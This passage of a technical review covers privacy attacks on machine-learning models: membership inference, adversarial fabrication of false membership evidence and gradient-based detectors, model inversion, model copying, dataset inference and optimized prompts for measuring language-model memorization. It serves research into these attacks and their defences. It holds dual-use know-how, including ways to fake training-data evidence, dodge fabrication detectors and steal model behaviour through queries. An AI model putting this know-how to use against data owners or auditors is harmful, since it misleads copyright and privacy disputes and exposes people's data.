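|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA, online | 256 | Half | 18 | Confidence | None |
| Canary, online | 64 | Half | 10 | Confidence | Adam with projection |
| AMIA | 100 | Half | 1 | Confidence | PGD |
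| YOQO, online | 32 | Half | 1 | Label | Gradient descent with no projection |
| OSLO | 6 to 18 | None | 1 | Label | PGD variants with a growing budget |

Comparing attacks by their number of models can be misleading, because only some attacks can reuse their models for different records. OSLO can use the same models for any record outside their training data. Online YOQO, as Wu and colleagues describe it, trains 16 new IN models for every record, so testing 1,000 records would take 16,000 IN models. LiRA, Canary and AMIA use the same models for all the records the attacker knows about in advance.

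Training shadow models is practical for small images. Carlini and colleagues trained each CIFAR model in six minutes, so training 256 in sequence takes about 26 hours, and they found little benefit beyond 64. Making canaries adds little time. Wen and colleagues needed 2.4 seconds per record for ten canaries, compared with 0.6 seconds for LiRA's ten queries. Most attackers would be unable to train even six shadow models comparable to a large commercial model. All five attacks also assume that the attacker has plenty of data similar to the target's training set, which may be harder to obtain for medical records than for photographs.

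Some later attacks still use shadow models for comparison but don't optimize the perturbation. In *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) move each image in equal steps towards a completely white image and record when the label changes. They measure the same distance on OUT models, fit a normal distribution to those distances, and calculate how far the target model's distance lies above it. The attack takes 5 to 30 queries per record and builds them without gradients. In some cases it identified more than ten times as many members as the other label-only attacks tested, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Moving towards white isn't the shortest way across the decision boundary, so this result is further evidence that comparing each record with OUT models matters more than finding the best perturbation.

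That attack also requires the attacker to first ask the target to label 20,000 images for training the shadow models. *LoMime* (2026) moves all the queries into this first stage. The attacker uses the target's labels to train a copy of it, then tests every record on the copy. On purchase, location and hospital data, building the copy took about as many queries as a standard label-only attack needs to test 1% of the training records. The accuracy of membership inference on the copy was within one percentage point of its accuracy on the target. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) addresses the other main burden, training the shadow models, by letting them share parts so that the attacker doesn't have to train each one from scratch.

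## Perturbing a record so that it passes for training data

Membership inference can also serve as evidence. *HoneyImage* (2025) describes it as a way for image dataset owners to check whether someone else's model used their data. Other proposed uses include copyright claims, privacy audits and checks that a company has deleted a person's data. These uses give some people a reason to falsify the result, and the usual tests are designed for unaltered records. Altering a record with PGD can make it pass for training data of a model that never trained on it.

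Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe several people who might perturb images this way in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*. A claimant could alter their own private pictures and accuse a company of training on them. A rival could upload altered images to a shared dataset so that auditors wrongly conclude that a competitor used them. A developer could release altered images as decoys to mislead anyone probing its model for training data.

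Rezaei and Liu (2022) set a close precedent in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, although Gao and colleagues present the weakness as previously undocumented. Rezaei and Liu imagined a trial in which an auditor names records that a developer supposedly trained on. The developer responds by showing the judge similar non-members that the auditor's test also labels as members. One of their three ways to obtain such records is to perturb a non-member until the model's internal representation of it nearly matches that of a named record. On records obtained in these ways, false positive rates were up to several thousand times higher than on the whole dataset. In Gao and colleagues' attack, the accuser presents the false evidence instead, and the perturbation directly targets the model's confidence.

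### The member fabrication attack

The attacker has a non-member $x$ with true label $y$ and may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The attack uses the reversed version of PGD, which lowers the loss on the true label, and makes two changes to the steps:

$$m_{k+1} = \beta m_k + (1-\beta)\,\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x_k), y)$$

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\left(x_k - \alpha_k \cdot \text{sign}(m_{k+1})\right), \qquad \alpha_k = \alpha_0\,\frac{1+\cos(\pi k/N)}{2}$$

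The first change is momentum. The attack follows $m$, a running average of the gradients in which each new gradient has a weight of one quarter when $\beta = 0.75$. The second is a step size that shrinks along a cosine curve. Gao and colleagues used 100 steps and a first step of $\epsilon/4$, so with a budget of 4/255, the step size starts at 1/255, falls to half of that after 50 steps and is almost zero at the end. The shrinking step lets the attack settle at a point of high confidence instead of jumping back and forth across it. The attack returns the lowest-loss point it found.

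Gao and colleagues measured success by the error area (1 minus the AUROC), which here is the probability that a random fabricated member gets a higher membership score than a random real one. The table gives the error area of the loss attack with a budget of 4/255.

| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3685 | 0.1039 |
| One reversed step (FGSM) | 0.7706 | 0.3445 |
| Reversed PGD, fixed step | 0.9399 | 0.5917 |
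| Reversed Auto-PGD | 0.9369 | 0.5880 |
| Cosine steps | 0.9444 | 0.6120 |
| Cosine steps and momentum | 0.9451 | 0.6136 |

An error area of 0.94 means that fabricated members usually look more like members than real ones do. The refinements add little, since plain reversed PGD already reaches 0.9399 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5917 on CIFAR-100. Almost all of the small improvement comes from the cosine steps, and taking many steps instead of one matters far more than the refinements do.

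Even a very small budget works on CIFAR-10, where the error area is 0.597 at 1/255 and 0.776 at 2/255. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, it was 0.792 at 0.5/255. The ImageNet-100 result may not carry over to a real dispute, because saving the image could round away changes that small.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021), in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, found that modern networks are often overconfident on images they never trained on, including images unlike their training data. Membership tests based on confidence therefore produce many false positives even on unaltered records, and the attack exploits this weakness.

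### Why it also misleads stronger tests

Most membership tests use the model's confidence in the true label, so a perturbation aimed at the loss attack can affect them too. Gao and colleagues tried three tests that use shadow models. Attack R uses 100 models that didn't train on the record, while LiRA and RMIA each use 100 that did and 100 that didn't. The table gives error areas for unaltered non-members and for fabricated members, again with a budget of 4/255.

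| Test | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, fabricated | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.369 | 0.945 | 0.104 | 0.614 |
| Attack R | 0.311 | 0.885 | 0.102 | 0.522 |
| LiRA | 0.281 | 0.352 | 0.042 | 0.340 |
| RMIA | 0.283 | 0.350 | 0.081 | 0.318 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack barely affected LiRA and RMIA, which still ranked the real member higher about 65% of the time. They did worse on images of house numbers, where LiRA's error area rose from 0.394 to 0.591. Whether fabrication reliably fools the strongest tests therefore depends on the dataset.

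Gao and colleagues attribute the effect on LiRA to its likelihoods increasing with confidence. This is always true of Carlini and colleagues' offline version, but the online version compares two fitted normal distributions, so very high confidence can count against membership. Suppose the rescaled confidence has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for the OUT models, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for the IN models. A rescaled confidence above about 8.1 is then more likely under the OUT distribution.

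| Target's confidence | Rescaled | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9933 | 5 | 180 |
| 0.9975 | 6 | 806 |
| 0.9997 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.9999 | 9 | 0.001 |

A fabricator who pushes the target model's confidence to 0.9999 overshoots, because models trained on the record almost never reach that confidence on it. Transfer may also protect LiRA, because if the auditor runs the shadow models on the altered image too, the perturbation may raise the OUT models' confidence and make the target's high confidence less unusual.

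### Detecting fabrication from the gradient

Gao and colleagues propose a detector that labels a record as a fabricated member if the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input, $\|\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\|$, is below a threshold. This length tends to shrink as the attack proceeds. In the logistic model from earlier, the gradient is $-(1-p)$ times the weights, so when the reversed rule raises $p$ from 0.69 to 0.85, the gradient's length falls from 0.69 to 0.35.

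In the logistic model the gradient reveals nothing that the confidence doesn't. To check whether this is also true of a neural network, Gao and colleagues compared gradient lengths for real and fabricated members with similar confidence:

| Confidence | 0.90–0.95 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real members | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Fabricated members | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

This is the best evidence for the detector. The published margins on these figures are 0.14 to 0.21. If they are standard deviations and the lengths are roughly normal, the detector would rank a random pair correctly 90% to 95% of the time, even when the model is similarly confident about both images. Puzzlingly, $1-p$ falls about fivefold from the first column to the last, but the gradients shorten by only a quarter to a third, so the logits would have to be more than three times as steep at the more confident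 images. The table also stops at a confidence of 0.99, and a successful attack probably takes many images beyond that.

The theoretical support is a theorem about a single small step. Let $g$ be the gradient at $x$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and assume that the budget is small enough for a second-order approximation to hold. After the step $x' = x - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g)$, the squared length of the new gradient is approximately

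$$\|g\|^2 - 2\alpha\, g^\top H\, \text{sign}(g) + \alpha^2\, \text{sign}(g)^\top H^2\, \text{sign}(g)$$

This is smaller than $\|g\|^2$ whenever

$$0 < \alpha < \frac{2\, g^\top H\, \text{sign}(g)}{\text{sign}(g)^\top H^2\, \text{sign}(g)}$$

The theorem states that such an $\alpha$ exists, but the proof relies on the unstated assumption that $g^\top H\,\text{sign}(g)$ is positive. If it is negative, no positive step satisfies the condition. In the earlier example where the loss rises by $d - 2.5d^2$, the slope at $d = 0.1$ is 0.5. A reversed step of 0.05 lowers the loss and moves the input to $d = 0.05$, where the slope has grown to 0.75.

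Even where the theorem holds, it only relates the gradient's length to its earlier length. The detector works only if the gradient ends up shorter than those of real members. Non-members tend to start with longer gradients, so a gradient can shrink and still be longer than a member's. The case for the detector is therefore empirical.

### Would an upper limit on confidence be enough?

To test the detector, Gao and colleagues first ran the loss attack and kept only the records it labelled as members. Among these, the detector separated fabricated from real CIFAR-10 members with an AUROC of 0.911. Two older detectors, which look for unusual activity inside the network, did much worse.

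The loss alone may detect fabrications about as well. Since fabricated CIFAR-10 members have lower loss than real ones in 94.5% of pairs, an auditor who treats lower loss as a sign of fabrication gets an AUROC of 0.945. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second covers all records, including those that failed the loss test. But they suggest that a two-sided threshold, which rejects records with suspiciously high confidence as well as those with low confidence, would catch many fabrications. Gao and colleagues don't report this baseline.

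A two-sided threshold, which adds an upper limit on confidence, would reject real members that the model classifies with very high confidence, such as the many training images with zero loss in Song and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. It would also help less on CIFAR-100, where reading the loss in reverse gives only 0.614.

Both the attack and the main detector need white-box access. A claimant who can only query a model would have to estimate its gradients. Gao and colleagues suggest existing methods for this but do not report how well the attack works with estimated gradients. For the detector, they estimate the gradient from confidence values along 100 random directions, which takes about 200 queries per record and lowers the AUROC to about 0.82. In a copyright dispute, the accused developer has the weights and could run the stronger white-box detector, but also has a reason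 to dismiss real members as fabricated.

### A membership test with a gradient weight

Instead of running a separate detector, an auditor can build the gradient into the membership test. Gao and colleagues multiply the test's score $S$ by a weight:

$$w(x,y) = \tanh\left(\lambda\, \|\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\|\right)$$

The tanh weight rises from 0 and levels off at 1 as the gradient gets longer, so a record with a tiny gradient loses most of its score, while an ordinary non-member with a very long gradient gains nothing extra. The score has to be positive, because multiplying a negative score by a small weight would raise it.

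The test set was half real members, a quarter fabricated members and a quarter unaltered non-members. The table gives results for $\lambda = 5$ and a budget of 4/255.

| Test and dataset | AUROC, original | AUROC, weighted | Members found at 1% FPR, original | Members found at 1% FPR, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA, CIFAR-10 | 0.683 | 0.793 | 2.80% | 4.55% |
| LiRA, CIFAR-100 | 0.809 | 0.841 | 9.90% | 11.60% |
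| LiRA, house numbers | 0.508 | 0.727 | 1.05% | 2.70% |
| RMIA, CIFAR-10 | 0.683 | 0.783 | 8.55% | 10.90% |
| RMIA, CIFAR-100 | 0.801 | 0.789 | 26.35% | 20.45% |
| RMIA, house numbers | 0.522 | 0.776 | 7.10% | 7.55% |

The weight usually raises the AUROC substantially, most of all for Attack R, from 0.402 to 0.775 on CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 1% the gains are small, and the weighted LiRA still misses at least 88% of members. On CIFAR-100, RMIA found fewer members at that rate with the weight than without it, for every value of $\lambda$ tried. Setting $\lambda$ to 35 lowers LiRA's AUROC on house numbers from 0.727 to 0.581, so Gao and colleagues advise choosing $\lambda$ in advance on a shadow model with simulated fabrications.

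The weight seems to matter mainly for records on which the model is extremely confident. In the confidence table, a fabricated member has a gradient length of 0.49 and a real one has 0.82, which give weights of 0.985 and 0.999. These weights are too close to change much. The improvement must come from records with far shorter gradients, and an upper limit on confidence might reject many of the same records. Every reported result includes fabricated records, so it isn't clear how much accuracy an auditor would lose by using the weight when no records are fabricated.

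### Attackers who know about the detector

Gao and colleagues tested an attacker who gives up some confidence to try to keep the gradient from shrinking. They ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with LiRA as the membership test.

| Strength of the gradient term | LiRA's error area | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.352 | 0.911 |
| 0.05 | 0.329 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.305 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 0.288 | 0.591 |

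Without fabrication, LiRA's error area is 0.281. At the strongest setting, the detector barely works, but the attack also has almost no effect on LiRA. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gradient is "a structurally unavoidable barrier" to fabrication.

That claim goes further than the evidence. The printed objective is $p_y(x+\delta) - \lambda_\text{adv}\|\nabla_x \ell\|$, which rewards shorter gradients, and those are what the detector checks for. The reported gradients grew longer, so the minus sign may be a misprint, but a reader can't tell which attack produced the table. The theorem doesn't establish a barrier either, since it covers one small step and doesn't rule out nearby inputs with both high confidence and a gradient of normal length. The experiment also uses LiRA on CIFAR-10, which the ordinary attack hardly fooled.

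A simpler evasion is to stop the attack early, at a confidence of 0.99 if that is typical of real members. The record then passes the loss test and any upper limit on confidence, and its gradient has had less time to shrink. The confidence table suggests that the detector might still work, but the fabricated members with moderate confidence in that table may be images on which the full attack could get no further. Easier images on which the attack was stopped early could differ from these. Gao and colleagues didn't test an attacker who aims for the confidence and gradient length of a typical member.

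### When the auditor has the original record

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fabrication fails if the auditor can get the unaltered record from a source other than the claimant. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) assumes that the arbiter obtains a separate copy of a public dataset. But the claimant may hold the only copy of a private photograph.

A trusted timestamp would help in that case. An attacker who needs the target's gradients can't begin until the model exists, so nobody could have fitted a record to the model if the record was timestamped before training began. But timestamps may not be enough. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied claims that one model is a stolen copy of another. They show that even with timestamps, a dishonest accuser could prepare false evidence in advance, using adversarial examples that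 transfer to models trained later. Gao and colleagues don't test whether fabricated membership transfers in this way.

Someone can also corrupt the test without changing the submitted record. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (*What Really is a Member?*, 2025) planted altered texts in the data used to fine-tune a language model. Some made members look like non-members, and others made non-members look like members. They counted a text as a member if it shared any run of seven words or word fragments with the training data. Under that definition, the AUROC of the loss test fell from 0.587 to 0.252. The test that did best on clean data, which compares the loss with a second model's, fell furthest, from 0.647 to 0.089. They also proved that, when the planted texts imitate their targets well, a test that is more accurate on clean data is easier to mislead this way.

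An accused developer might instead disguise the training data. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), Ertan, Böge and colleagues fine-tuned language models on paraphrases, then ran nine membership tests on the original texts. The tests became much less accurate, although the models had still learned the content. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US copyright case, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model.

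False evidence can arise even when no one is dishonest. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned language models on news articles, many of which appear on several sites in slightly different versions. They set LiRA's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%, using models that had seen no version of the article being tested. When a model had trained on another version but not the article itself, LiRA labelled the article a member 99.7% of the time. LiRA did detect whether some version had been in the training data, with an AUROC of 0.98. A publisher may want to know that, but it doesn't establish that the developer used the publisher's own copy.

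## PGD in model inversion, model copying and tests of dataset ownership

Membership inference starts with a record that someone already holds. Gradient steps on an input can also help an attacker without a record learn what the training data looked like, a competitor copy the model, or a data owner prove that a model was built on their data. These methods keep PGD's repeated gradient step, but most replace its fixed limit on distance from a record with another constraint.

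### Model inversion

To reconstruct what the training data for one class look like, a model inversion attacker uses the model's weights to change an image until the model gives that class a very high score. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, start from a plain grey image and repeat

$$x^{t+1} = \text{clip}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \nabla_x z_c(x^t)\right)$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of the chosen class and the clipping keeps every pixel between 0 and 255. They call this "very similar" to PGD. In the older mathematical sense it is gradient projection onto the set of valid images. But there is no budget $\epsilon$, so the image can move as far from the grey start as the pixel range allows, and the steps use the raw gradient instead of its sign.

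Mejia and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks: an ordinary VGG, an ordinary ResNet, and a ResNet trained on adversarial examples with a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The attack produced a single recognizable animal or vehicle from the adversarially trained network, but only sharp lines, checker patterns and repeated fragments of the class from the ordinary ones.

Their explanation is that an ordinary network has adversarial examples near almost every starting image, so the attack reaches one before producing anything recognizable. The ordinary ResNet classified the image as a bird after 3 iterations, and the robust one after 1,136. Part of that gap may come from the step size, because robust networks tend to have smaller gradients, which make raw-gradient steps shorter.

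The final scores are better evidence. The attack raised the bird logit to 150 on the ordinary ResNet, where training images average 11. When Mejia and colleagues gave that network the bird they had reconstructed from the robust network, the bird logit was 21. The ordinary network therefore scores a recognizable bird highly, but it scores meaningless patterns far higher, and gradient steps lead to those patterns.

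To measure the leak, Mejia and colleagues found the training image most similar to each reconstruction and computed the $\ell_2$ distance between them. The average was 82.4 for the robust network, 97.1 for the ordinary ResNet and 132.5 for the VGG. This is weak evidence that robust training exposes training images, because an image with mild colours is closer to most photographs than a garish one is, whatever the network was trained on. They also didn't measure the distance to bird photographs outside the training set, which might have been just as small.

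### A typical image or a training record

Mejia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether an attack has extracted a particular training image or a trend in the dataset. Their reconstructions look more like trends. Planes appeared against blue sky and boats on water, because most training images of those classes have such backgrounds. Dogs, which appear in many settings in the training images, were reconstructed against plain, contrasting colours. Lettering on trucks came out as blurred lines.

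How much a typical image of a class reveals depends on what each class represents. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of birds, and a typical bird image reveals nothing about any one of them. In face recognition, each class is one person, so a typical image of the class shows that person's face, even if it matches no photograph in the training set.

In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested whether inverting face classifiers depends on memorized photographs. They used modern attacks that rely on a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. The attacker optimizes those numbers instead of the pixels, and the generator replaces the projection step by keeping every candidate a plausible face. These attacks resemble PGD less than Mejia and colleagues' attack does, but they still follow the target's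 gradients.

In one test, Torp and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training photographs. The network memorized 99.6% of the shuffled labels but got only 0.1% of test images right, and inversion failed. After shuffling, each class is a mixture of many people and has no typical face to recover. The gap attack would still be right almost every time on this network. In another test, they deleted more than 97% of the pixels in every training photograph, and inversion worked about as well as it did with the full photographs.

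Torp and colleagues attribute the leak to robust features, the visible patterns that a small perturbation can't easily change. When they reversed adversarial training so that a network relied on non-robust features, the share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%. This agrees with Mejia and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes the leak worse.

The size of the leak also depends on how researchers judge a reconstruction. They usually check whether a separate face classifier names the right person. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* scored the same reconstructions with an ordinary classifier and with an adversarially trained one:

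| Attacked model | Ordinary judge | Robust judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Adversarially trained, smaller budget | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Adversarially trained, larger budget | 43.0% | 90.1% |

Adversarial training seems to protect the people in the photographs when an ordinary model evaluates the reconstructed images, but to expose them when a robust model does. This may be because each evaluation model gives higher scores to images from models that use the same kind of features as it does. On a third measure, the distance to the person's real photographs in another face-recognition network, the ordinary target model falls between the two robust ones. Human evaluators could help settle the question, since the harm comes from people recognizing the face.

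A weak attack can also hide a privacy leak, just as it can hide a lack of robustness. Replacing an attack's loss function and raising its learning rate tenfold increased its success rate against one published defence from 10.5% to 69.2%.

### Copying a model

In model copying, also known as model extraction or model stealing, an attacker queries a target model and uses its answers to train a substitute that behaves in the same way. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, assume that the attacker has only a few real images and must make the other queries:

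1. Send the real images to the target and train a substitute on the labels it returns.
2. For each labelled image, pick a wrong class at random and take several small gradient steps on the substitute towards that class.
3. Send the altered images to the target and add them, with its labels, to the training set.
4. Retrain the substitute and repeat from item 2.

The second item is targeted PGD without a random start. The attacker divides the budget equally among the steps, so the image can't leave the allowed range and needs no projection. But the budget applies to each round separately, and later rounds also start from images altered in earlier ones, so after several rounds a query can be far from any real image.

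The altered images are useful because they lie near the substitute's decision boundary, where the target's label shows on which side the target puts the image. For images deep inside a class, the label usually confirms what the substitute already predicts. The attacker learns something from either answer, so the query doesn't have to fool the target.

Juuti and colleagues copied a classifier of handwritten digits and one of traffic signs, starting with ten real images per class. The table gives the agreement between substitute and target on test images, averaged with equal weight for each class. The results in the last two rows took just over 100,000 queries in total.

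| Queries | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 82.9% | 32.0% |
| With targeted gradient queries | 97.9% | 47.6% |
| With random colour changes | 88.9% | 62.5% |

Gradient queries helped, but on traffic signs random changes of colour helped more. Juuti and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker's few images differed in contrast from the target's training data. Real images were far more efficient than either method. With 50 real images per class and no altered ones, agreement was 93% on digits and 47% on traffic signs. About 2,000 real photographs of signs did as well as 430 photographs plus 110,000 gradient queries.

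The gradient queries helped much more with making adversarial examples on the substitute that also fool the target. On traffic signs, the success rate of targeted examples rose from 16.9% to 84.8%, compared with 27.5% for random colour changes. The queries therefore helped the substitute copy the position of the target's decision boundary more than they helped it copy the target's ordinary predictions.

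The attacker gets a copy of the model's behaviour but no training records. The copy can still be a step towards a privacy attack, because it provides gradients that the target's owner keeps hidden.

Such queries also form a pattern, because each lies a regular distance from an earlier one. Juuti and colleagues' detector raises an alarm when the distances between a client's queries stop following a normal distribution. It caught the attack on the digit model within 140 queries, of which the first 100 were real images. On traffic signs, it missed the attack at two of the three reported thresholds. *D-ADD* (2025) found that the detector doesn't work against later copying attacks that send ordinary pictures from other datasets.

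### Combining weak evidence from many records

A data owner can use distances to the decision boundary to support a claim that someone else copied their data or model. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, reason that the owner's training records should lie unusually far from the decision boundaries of any model built from the owner's data, whether directly or by copying the owner's model. Their white-box method takes gradient steps from a record towards each wrong class until the model predicts that class, for at most 500 steps. This resembles targeted PGD with early stopping, but the method doesn't limit the size of the perturbation beyond clipping pixels to the valid range, and it returns a distance instead of a success or failure.

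With ten classes and three norms, the method produces up to 30 distances per record. The owner trains a small network on distances measured on their own model, so that it turns each record's distances into one score that separates private training records from public ones. They then score both groups on the suspect model and compare the averages with a t-test. Single-record membership attacks use distance in a similar way, but this method tests whether the suspect model used the dataset at all.

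Maini and colleagues explain the advantage of pooling with a linear classifier. Each of its $m$ training records has $D$ coordinates of pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and training adds each record's noise to the weights. When the classifier sees a training record again, it multiplies that noise by weights that contain a copy of it, which raises the margin by $D\sigma^2$ on average. The noise from all the other records changes the margin by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma^2\sqrt{mD}$. The shift, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

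$$\frac{D\sigma^2}{\sigma^2\sqrt{mD}} = \sqrt{\frac{D}{m}}$$

With 50,000 training records and 900 noise coordinates, the shift is 0.13, and the best threshold on one record is right about 53% of the time. Averaging over many records leaves the shift unchanged but shrinks the random part. If the owner pools all 50,000 records, the chance of a wrong verdict is about $10^{-26}$.

An owner wouldn't want to reveal 50,000 private records, but a test on 50 would be right only 63% of the time in this linear example. Pooling 50 records works only if each one carries a stronger signal. Suppose members score on average half a standard deviation higher than non-members, so that the best threshold on one record is right 60% of the time. The difference between two averages of $k$ records has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/k}$ standard deviations.

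| Records in each group | Standard error | Shift divided by standard error | Typical p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 3.54 | 0.0002 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups had the same average. Fifty records give fairly strong evidence, but one is too few to support a conclusion.

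The signals in Maini and colleagues' experiments were even stronger. The table gives p-values for CIFAR-10 with ten private records. It compares the gradient method with a simpler one called Blind Walk, which moves a record in random directions and measures how far the record moves before the label changes.

| Suspect model | Gradient steps | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's own model | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-42}$ |
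| New architecture trained on the owner's data | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
| Fine-tuned copy | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-27}$ |
| Copy trained on the owner's model's labels | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| Independent model | 1 | 0.675 |

Random directions usually did better than gradient steps, although they need only labels. Maini and colleagues suggest that gradient steps find rare weak spots, which exist even around training records, whereas random directions measure the typical distance to the boundary. Gradient steps did better in some cases on CIFAR-100, where the random method failed to detect models trained on the victim's answers.

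### False accusations

A pooled test responds to any difference between the two groups of records, whatever the cause. If the private records are easier to classify than the public ones, the arithmetic in the table of weak signals still applies, and adding records makes a false accusation look more certain.

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found that the original evaluation on an independent model had been too easy. That model had trained on the same public records used as the comparison group, so the owner's records were unlikely to look more like its training data. Szyller and colleagues instead split the CIFAR-10 training set in half, gave one half to the owner and trained an independent model on the other. With ten private records and random directions, the test wrongly identified the independent model as stolen, with a p-value of about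 $10^{-8}$. On CIFAR-100 the p-value was about $10^{-2}$. Revealing more records made the false positive stronger.

They prove that networks trained on data from the same distribution tend to have similar margins, and conclude that the test can't tell such networks apart. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the independent model was trained on neither the owner's records nor the public ones, so it should have treated the two groups alike unless the groups themselves differed. The problem seems to be general, since *Holmes* (2025) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with two other architectures and reports a wrong verdict in every case.

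A thief can also avoid detection by using PGD for adversarial training. Szyller and colleagues trained a model this way on the owner's stolen data, with a budget of 10/255. The p-values rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, too high to support an accusation, while accuracy fell by 6 and 13 points. Adversarial training usually makes membership easier to infer, but the test probably failed here because the owner's scoring network had been trained using an ordinary model and not a robust one, on which members look different. Szyller and colleagues added more noise during the test, but this didn't help.

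Later work applied dataset inference to language models, using scores based on the probability of the text instead of distances to a decision boundary. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) notes that such a test needs known members and non-members, along with separate data for setting the threshold. Suitable non-members are hard to find because they must closely resemble the members. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) compared blog posts by the same author and found that small differences in topic and wording caused a significant number of false accusations. An author could exploit this by choosing unpublished texts that differ from the published ones.

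That paper proposes generating the comparison texts with a language model. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried this on small sets of benchmark questions, and the test was right in only 12 of 32 cases. Here it mostly erred the other way, by missing data the model had trained on. The generated texts were easy to tell from real ones, and this difference outweighed the membership signal. The difference largely disappeared when the generator had far more text to learn from.

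### Optimized inputs for language models

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token can't be changed by 0.01 the way a pixel value can, so PGD's small steps don't apply directly. But the model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient with respect to those numbers estimates which replacement tokens would lower the loss. The estimate is often wrong because swapping a token is a large jump. A common search method called GCG therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist, then runs the model on the candidates and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The vocabulary replaces the pixel range, and a limit on the number of tokens replaces the perturbation budget.

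An optimized prompt creates a problem that a small image perturbation doesn't. If the prompt is long enough, it can contain the information that the tester then finds in the output. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) deals with this by counting tokens. For a text $y$, the search looks for the shortest prompt $x^*$ that makes the model output $y$ exactly, and the compression ratio is

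$$\frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

If a 15-token prompt produces a 60-token passage, the ratio is 4, and much of the passage must have come from the model. Repetitive text is easy to compress even if it was not in the training data, so the paper suggests comparing the ratio with that of an ordinary compression program. A high ratio is good evidence of memorization, but a low one may only mean that the search missed a shorter prompt.

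The 2024 survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* links this ratio to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. It also describes a measure based on soft tokens, which are lists of numbers that needn't match any word in the vocabulary. A tester can therefore optimize them with ordinary gradient steps, but needs access to the model's internals to do so.

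Testers also use optimized inputs to check unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) optimizes a short run of extra tokens to make the model more likely to produce the first 16 tokens of the deleted answers. It then adds the same tokens to other questions about deleted data and counts how often the model produces the answers. Testing on other questions guards against a prompt that contains its own answer, because those answers were not used in the optimization. The result measures how well the developer removed the data as a whole, but gives little evidence about whether any one record was in it.

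In *REMIND*, Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025) look for traces of deleted data without optimizing the input. They make slightly altered versions of a text and measure how much the model's loss varies among them. The loss varied less for texts the model had unlearned than for texts it had kept or never seen. Unlearning can therefore reveal which texts the developer tried to remove, even to someone without access to the model's gradients.

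## Defences and the limit set by differential privacy

Developers can defend against membership inference by changing what the model reveals, how closely it fits its training records, or the training algorithm. Only the third option, through differential privacy, gives a mathematical limit that holds against every attack, including future ones.

### Changing the outputs

Many membership attacks use a second classifier to interpret the target model's confidence values, and this classifier is as vulnerable to adversarial examples as any other. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) uses this vulnerability as a defence. It leaves the target model unchanged and adds noise to its confidence values, chosen so that the attacker's classifier does no better than random guessing.

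The defender doesn't know the attacker's classifier, so they train their own and rely on the noise transferring. For each query, MemGuard does the following:

1. Take gradient steps on the logits until the defender's classifier gives a membership probability of about 0.5. Penalties keep the noise small and the predicted label unchanged.
2. Return the noisy values with probability $p$ and the true values otherwise. The defender sets $p$ to keep the average distortion within a limit.
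3. Make that random choice from a hash of the query, so that an attacker who repeats the query gets the same answer.

The gradient steps have a fixed length, as in PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget. Projection is unnecessary because softmax turns any logits into valid probabilities. Jia and colleagues aim for 0.5 because an attacker who knew that the noise reversed the classifier's answers could reverse them back.

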